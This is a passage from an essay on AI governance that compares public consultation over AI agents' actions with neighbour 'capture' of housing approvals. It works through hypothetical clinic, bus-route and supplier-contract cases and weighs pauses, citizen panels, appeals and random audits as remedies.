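| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

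Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Consultation also tended to come late, when people could test a prototype but not question its purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with the people it would affect. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

Kallina and colleagues recruited most survey respondents through a paid research platform that couldn't filter for AI workers, so they relied on respondents' own accounts of their experience. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably keener on consultation than their coworkers, which makes the lack of shared decisions more striking.

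The company that hosts a consultation decides who comes, when, and what they may discuss. If anyone captures the process, it will probably be the company, rather than outsiders like the neighbours at a housing hearing. A legal duty might help a little. Only 28% of the practitioners consulted people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked those requirements among their most important reasons.

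### The "Right to AI"

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a much stronger "Right to AI", which would let individuals and communities help set an AI system's objectives, its use of data and the risks it may take. They distinguish this from a right to an explanation or an appeal, which only helps one person correct one result.

They make four arguments for it. The first is democratic and close to the all-affected principle. AI systems influence who gets a loan or a university place, so the people subject to them should have some say. The second is that systems trained on large datasets can miss the values of minorities, who would notice what the designers had overlooked. They also worry that if a few companies control the systems that filter information, people will find it harder to form independent views. Finally, they argue that society produces the data AI learns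 from, and should share control of it.

The democratic argument applies most directly to an agent's actions, though it doesn't settle how much influence each person should have. The argument from data would instead give a say to everyone whose writing or photographs went into the training data, few of whom will ever be patients at a particular clinic.

Mushkani and colleagues describe a ladder of participation. At the bottom, people are customers who may fill in a survey. Higher up, companies invite feedback or governments set rules. At the top, citizens' assemblies and jointly owned data trusts oversee AI systems, while specialists handle technical details.

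The proposed Right to AI takes its name from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "Right to the City" and draws on Jane Jacobs, who campaigned against large redevelopment schemes in American cities. Neighbours' say over housing owes much to the same opposition to redevelopment, so it is fair to ask whether similar groups would capture the Right to AI.

Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded institutions can dominate the agenda, and that critics expect bodies made up of citizens to amplify local biases. They reply that carefully designed conflict resolution can limit local bias. The housing evidence suggests this is not enough, because conflict resolution can only address disagreements among the people who take part.

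### When should we expect capture?

The evidence on housing suggests four conditions that make capture likely:

1. The people who lose are few and easy to identify, so each has a lot at stake.
2. The people who gain are scattered or absent.
3. Someone decides each case separately and has discretion, so pressure can change the result.
4. Delay costs the objectors little.

Under the attendance rule, the first two conditions explain why opponents turn up and supporters stay at home, and the other two explain why turning up works. By-right approval targets the third condition, and requiring people who appeal to post a bond targets the fourth.

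The list is an untested reading of research on housing, and none of the research on AI described above measured capture. Shi and DiFranzo counted what documents reveal, Kallina and colleagues asked practitioners about their work, and Mushkani and colleagues argued from principles and case studies. The three invented cases that follow are therefore predictions. A test would give a random half of the people affected by an agent the right to object, record who objected, and compare outcomes for everyone in both halves, including those who stayed silent.

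### Moving clinic appointments

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to rearrange its diary so doctors can see urgent patients within two days. To free a long enough slot, the agent usually has to move four other patients to later dates.

If those patients could pause a move by objecting, all four conditions would hold. The clinic knows who they are. The urgent patient doesn't know a slot is at stake. The agent could always move someone else, and an objector keeps the original appointment while the clinic considers the objection.

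Even a low rate of objection would cause trouble. If each patient has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that all four accept is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Someone would therefore object to about a third of the rearrangements, even though nine patients in ten are happy to move. In those cases, the urgent patient would have to wait while the clinic dealt with the objection or the agent found another four people.

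The clinic might then set the agent to avoid objections, which it could do by moving the appointments of patients who never object. Someone who reads English poorly or rarely checks their phone could lose one appointment after another. Even without a hearing or an angry crowd, the patients who complain would be steering a service meant for everybody.

Some of the objections would deserve to succeed. A patient who has waited eight months for a scan and arranged for a carer to come along has far more to lose than one with a routine check-up. Colorado's law makes a similar distinction by excluding "routine scheduling" unless it materially influences access to a service such as health care. The law probably wouldn't cover a two-day delay to a check-up, but it might cover a two-month delay to a scan.

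### Redrawing bus routes

A city's AI system proposes to close a bus stop that 60 people use each day, so that buses can take a more direct route. The 60 would each walk an extra ten minutes, a total of 600 minutes. Another 6,000 passengers would each save one minute.

The people who use the stop have a reason to come to a meeting, but hardly anyone else will give up an evening to save a minute on the bus. If the council considers each change separately, and the buses keep to the old route until it decides, the hearing will be much like one about apartments. There may even be abutters, if the new route runs past people's homes.

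But the people who would lose out may be people the city ought to protect. A passenger who uses a wheelchair might not be able to reach the next stop at all, and adding up minutes doesn't show that. A campaign to save the stop isn't capture merely because 6,000 people would gain from closing it.

The council could weaken the third condition by voting on the whole network at once, much as a city can debate a zoning plan instead of each building. Passengers would then have more at stake, because a typical journey might become several minutes longer or shorter. This works only if the plan stays fixed for a while. An AI system could redraw the routes every night, which would leave no settled plan to discuss.

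Neither Article 22 nor Colorado's law would help the passengers, because a bus route isn't a decision about a particular person. They would have to rely on whatever consultation ordinary transport law requires.

### Changing supplier contracts

A large retailer's AI agents make 5,000 changes a day to its contracts with suppliers, adjusting prices, quantities and delivery dates. Each supplier can see the changes to its own contract, so the losers are easy to identify. But there are thousands of them, while the main winner is the retailer, a single company that is present to take part in any consultation.

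Objecting may also be expensive. A small supplier might stand to lose $500 from a change but earn $200,000 a year from the retailer. Even an objection certain to succeed wouldn't be worthwhile if it raised the chance of losing a year's business by more than 0.25%. A homeowner who speaks against a building runs no comparable risk, because the developer isn't the homeowner's main customer.

A manufacturer whose products the retailer can't do without has much less to fear, so most of the objections would come from the strongest suppliers. If the retailer gave way to them and looked for its savings elsewhere, the small suppliers would pay for the concessions. Firms with bargaining power would then have captured the consultation, even though the small suppliers may have more at stake.

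Suppliers usually have a stronger formal right than consultation, since neither side can normally change a contract alone unless the contract allows it. But a small supplier may sign a contract that allows it, or agree to every change.

| Condition for capture | Clinic appointments | Bus routes | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losers few and identifiable | Yes | Mostly | Identifiable, but not few |
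| Winners scattered or absent | Yes | Yes | No, the retailer gains most |
| Separate decisions, with discretion | Yes, unless fixed rules bind the agent | Only if the council takes each change separately | Yes |
| Delay costs objectors little | Yes | Yes | Not for small suppliers |

### Where the comparison with housing fails

The people affected by many AI actions are harder to identify than a building's neighbours. A Massachusetts town can take the neighbours' names from the property-tax list, but no list exists of the people who would have bought a train ticket if an AI agent hadn't bought it first. An organisation could try to compile one by tracking what everyone looks at and where they go. Shi and DiFranzo warn that keeping fuller records to hold agents to account can become surveillance. They suggest telling an affected person only about the action that involved them, the authority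 behind it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected.

The number of actions is another problem. A planning board may hear a few projects in an evening. If someone spent half an hour on each of the retailer's 5,000 daily changes, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 330 full-time staff. If suppliers objected to only 2% of the changes, seven people could manage. But if suppliers used AI to write an objection to every change, as some English residents already do with planning applications, the retailer would again need 330 staff or have to let another AI system answer. The two systems might reach sensible compromises, but most people would expect consultation to mean that a person considers the objection.

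Speed also makes a pause more powerful. An extra 197 days of review is a long time for a developer, but the building may stand for a century. A one-day pause on a delivery that a shop needs this afternoon amounts to a refusal. Companies therefore have good reason to resist any right to pause their agents, and lawmakers may decide not to create one. That would prevent abuse of the right, but it would also leave the affected people without its protection.

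The most important difference may be who makes the decision. A housing board decides between the developer and the neighbours, and works for neither. A company that uses an agent often proposes the action, carries it out and hears the complaint. Colorado's human reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the AI system, but still answers to the company whose decision is in question. A council redrawing bus routes faces elections, but the retailer doesn't, so an objector's best hope may be that the retailer needs the supplier.

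AI actions are often easier to reverse than housing decisions. It is very hard to move a finished apartment building, but a clinic can often restore an appointment and a retailer can repay a supplier. Shi and DiFranzo caution that undoing a command doesn't always undo its consequences, since restoring a file won't recall an e-mail the agent has already sent. Even so, people can leave more of these mistakes to a later appeal than they can in housing.

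### Pausing only for serious harm

A law could limit the right to pause an action to cases of severe or irreversible harm. Shi and DiFranzo argue similarly, from the operator's side, for checks just before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, or that affect people other than the person who gave the order. They oppose requiring approval for every step because people who face constant requests stop reading them.

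This would make the retailer's task manageable. If 1% of its changes would end a supplier's contract, spending half an hour on each would take 25 hours of work a day, which four people could handle. At the clinic, a patient could stop a move that pushed treatment beyond a medically safe date. The wheelchair user could keep the bus stop open until the city had arranged another way to travel.

It is hard to decide what counts as severe. If an objector's word is enough, many of the clinic's objectors will say their case is severe, but the company may find that very few are if it decides. Even a strict test may not prevent delay if filing an objection is enough to cause it, as with San Francisco's Discretionary Review. To avoid this, the law could list the harms that qualify, such as losing a home, a livelihood or urgent treatment, and someone independent could check each objection within an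 hour, before any longer pause began.

The rule also needs a default for when the reviewer runs out of time. In Massachusetts, a project counts as approved if the board misses its deadline. Blocking the action makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible, although this rewards objectors who delay the review.

### Panels that set the rules in advance

A representative panel could instead write the rules an agent must follow. Mushkani and colleagues describe WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm for allocating a charity's donations. When the researchers ran the algorithm on past data, it allocated more donations to organisations serving poorer areas with limited access to food than staff had. Participants also said they trusted the process more.

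This is encouraging, but a test on past data can't show how the algorithm would work in daily use. The participants also broadly shared the charity's aims. People who stand to lose an appointment or a bus stop may find it harder to agree.

The clinic looks like a good place to try a panel. The panel's members could decide that the agent may not move any patient's appointment twice or by more than a week, and may not move anyone who has already waited over six months. The agent could then apply these rules without asking each patient, which would remove most of the discretion that objectors could exploit. The rule against moving anyone twice would also protect patients who never complain.

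A clinic has an advantage over a town because many of the people who would gain from a better diary are already on its waiting list. The clinic could draw panel members from the list at random, alongside patients who have appointments. Many would decline, as most households did when Toronto recruited its planning panel, so the clinic would need to pay people for their time and check who was missing from the panel.

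A panel would achieve little if it came as late as most of the consultations Kallina and colleagues studied. If management has already told the agent to keep every doctor fully booked, patients who test the text messages can't change much. The panel has to discuss the objective, and the clinic has to publicly explain why it rejects any of the panel's rules.

Panels are harder to arrange for suppliers. Large suppliers can spare a lawyer to attend every meeting, and competing firms that agree on prices or terms may break competition law. An outside regulator could write basic rules for everyone, such as a minimum notice before a price cut, but organised firms would probably lobby the regulator too.

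### Appeals and random checks

Appeals after the fact best suit fast, reversible actions. The agent keeps working during an appeal, so an objector can't use delay to force a concession, which leaves much less room for an effective veto. The right to appeal is also the only one of the four rights that current law clearly provides, at least in part.

An appeal comes too late for a patient who has missed urgent treatment, and it can still harm people who take no part in it. If the clinic gives an objector their old slot back, another patient may have to move. The clinic could offer the objector the next free appointment instead. Repaying a supplier is simpler because the money comes from the retailer.

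Appeals also don't help people who don't know that an agent acted or are afraid to complain. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action a reference number that an affected person can use without access to the company's system. That would help a passenger whose booking had changed, but not a small supplier who was too afraid to use it.

Suppose 1% of the retailer's 5,000 daily changes are wrong, and one in ten of the suppliers affected by a mistake appeals. The retailer corrects five mistakes a day and leaves forty-five. An independent auditor who checked 500 changes at random would expect to find about five errors, whether or not anyone had complained. Five errors in one sample could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, but repeated checks would narrow the range and might reveal a fault that the retailer could fix for everyone. The small supplier would get its $500 back without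 having to object and risk being punished for it.
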